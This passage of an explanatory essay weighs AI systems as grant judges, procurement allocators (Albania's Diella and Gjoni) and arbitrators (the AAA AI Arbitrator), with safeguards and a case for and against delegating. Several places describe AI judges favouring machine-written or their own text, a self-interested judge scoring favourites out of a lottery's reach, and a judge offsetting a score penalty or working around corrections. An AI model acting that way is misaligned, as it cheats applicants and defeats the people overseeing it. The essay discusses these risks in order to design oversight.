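An allocator has a fixed supply, so each place it wrongly gives one person is taken from another. Suppose half of the foundation's 20 grants are close calls, each between an applicant who used a chatbot and an equally good one who didn't. A judge that picks chatbot text 70% of the time would give seven of those ten grants to chatbot users, while a fair judge would give them five. Adding two competent neutral judges would reduce the seven to six.

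Drawing lots would bring it to five. The British Academy has awarded some small research grants by lottery among applications that its assessors considered good enough. A lottery keeps both taste and self-interest out of the final choice, and it suits close calls because the applicants barely differ in merit. It is weaker protection against a self-interested judge, which could score its favorites above the range where the lottery applies.

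In public procurement, which is allocation on a larger scale, people's interests matter more than any interest of the AI. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Albania's government does not plan to delegate procurement exclusively to its AI minister, Diella. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told reporters that officials had only just finished writing the project's technical specifications, according to ABC Color. The government had never named anyone who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

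In November 2026 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a second system, Gjoni, which will focus on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. A manual check would help a losing bidder find a rigged specification or a missing document, but it would reveal less about bias, which shows only across many decisions. To detect bias, auditors would need all the bids, including the losing ones.

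IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders at AKSHI, the agency that runs it. But an official could still favor a bidder by writing criteria to suit that bidder, even if Diella applied them impartially. Diella's technology also comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, so a bid from either company would raise the question of a developer's stake in the outcome. Whatever Diella itself wants, Albania would need to separate the people who run the system from those who set the criteria, and keep both apart from the bidders.

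### Arbitrating disputes

AI arbitration has reached real use sooner. In autumn 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that provides private dispute resolution, launched an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process:

1. Both sides submit their claims and evidence, and the system describes each exhibit for the record.
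2. The system writes a summary of the case, which the parties can correct.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and confirms how the system should structure its legal analysis.
4. The system drafts an award, and the human arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues it.

Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) adds that both sides must opt in, and that the system selects the human arbitrator from the association's list. The parties can object to the choice.

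In this arrangement, consent and human review protect against both bias and self-interest. Parties who distrust the system can refuse it, provided that refusing does them little harm and they know how the system behaves. The human arbitrator can overrule a bad draft. But people who read a persuasive draft first may tend to agree with it, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't detect slight favoritism. The association could have arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before seeing the draft, then compare the results.

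*Arbitration* (2026), from the law firm Dechert, already advises parties to write for AI by using clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise statements. These would also help a human reader, so the advice does not prove that the AI is biased. The American Arbitration Association (2026) has also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a nonbinding decision. The simulator may encourage people to settle weak cases. If a party can run it repeatedly, they could also use it to find the wording that wins, which nobody can do with a human arbitrator.

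Lawmakers and courts disagree about how much of a decision an arbitrator may delegate to AI. A California law taking effect on January 1, 2027 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). Courts there may have to decide whether an arbitrator who revises an AI's draft award has delegated part of the decision. A Quebec court has annulled an award because the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to AI. The International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a framework that allows AI tools but leaves decisions with the arbitrator, according to Bolado's *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (2026).

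The construction disputes are between people or companies, but an AI arbiter is in a different position when one side is an AI agent or its owner. Suppose a village hires an agent to monitor its river, then refuses to pay because it believes the readings are wrong. The arbiter may prefer the style of the agent's filing because it is machine-written. It may also give another AI's account a little more credit, as Soffer's models did when AI assistants gave wrong answers. Putting both filings in one format would help with the style preference, but hiding the parties' identities won't solve the problem of extra credit, because the facts of the case reveal which side is an AI.

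The same model might even run both the agent and the arbiter. The AAA's system already produces a checklist of possible conflicts, which Dechert describes as a check on the human arbitrator. In disputes about agents, the list should also include the models each side used and the companies that own them. The parties could then insist on an arbiter from a developer with no connection to either side.

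Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, the victim may have nobody to sue. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or halt its software. They argue that the court would not need to decide whether the agent is conscious.

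Such a rule would give an agent something to lose, at least in the functional sense. If courts could also seize an AI arbiter's own funds under the rule, each of its decisions about when to penalize an agent would help determine how others might treat the arbiter. That would put it close to the position of Bentham's judges, who shaped the procedures that provided their profession's income. The parallel is weaker because arbitration awards do not normally bind later arbitrators. An arbiter with no funds or continuing project would have nothing to protect, so organizations should avoid giving either to an arbiter that will hear disputes about agents.

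### Safeguards for each role

| Role | Against a bias | Against an interest | Against either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of work | Hide authors' names, use one style, score criteria separately, calibrate against blind readers | Choose a model with no tie to any entrant, and don't tell it what depends on the verdict | Have people rescore a random sample and overrule errors |
| Allocator | Have people read the close calls, or draw lots among them | Give it no budget or project of its own and no say over its successor, and keep its operators apart from applicants | Publish criteria and results, and name a person who answers for each award |
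| Arbiter | Put both sides' filings in the same format | Use a developer unconnected to either side, and disclose every model and owner involved | Require informed consent, a human decision and a right of appeal |

An organization that confuses an interest with a bias will waste its effort. If it treats an interest as a bias, it may subtract two points from the scores while the judge compensates by recommending a larger grant. If it treats a shared bias as a company's interest, it may pay to replace the model with a competitor's that has the same bias. The safeguards in the last column work even if the organization doesn't know which problem it has, but they require people's time, which it wanted to save.

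### The case for delegating and the case for waiting

In early tests that the AAA cites, its AI Arbitrator cut costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%, compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Without such savings, a person with a small claim may get no hearing. A foundation that pays less for reviewing can also fund more projects.

People who want to delegate can also point out that human readers are biased. Researchers have documented for decades that recruiters discriminate by race, sex and age. A foundation cannot run the same human reader through 400 pairs a thousand times, or change her habits with one instruction. Copying an AI judge spreads its bias to every organization that uses it, but a developer who corrects the model can spread the correction just as widely.

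People who would rather wait can reply that the known corrections remove only part of the bias. After the best remedy in the hiring experiment, the three judges still favored their own summaries by 23 to 30 points, and the remedy relied on models that may not recognize good work. The judges were also older models, so the bias and the effect of the remedies may be larger or smaller in current ones. No experiment has yet shown that a capable judge would leave a correction alone if it had several ways around it. The AAA itself considers its system "not suitable" at present for complex disputes or those with live witnesses.

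Delay also harms people, such as those whose small claims never get a hearing. But trusting an AI judge too early is harder to reverse than waiting too long. A foundation that waits a year can still adopt an AI judge, probably a better one. If it replaces its expert readers too early, it loses the people who could tell it whether the judge is biased, and a rejected applicant cannot recover the lost year.

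A foundation could test an AI judge by having it score a full round while people make the awards without seeing the scores. The foundation could then ask its human readers whether the applicants the judge would have turned away deserved to lose. A company that provides arbitration could do the same with small disputes about documents, where both sides have agreed to take part. Disputes between people and AI agents are the worst place to start, because the AI arbiter is closest to being a party in them and there is little experience with such cases to check its decisions against.
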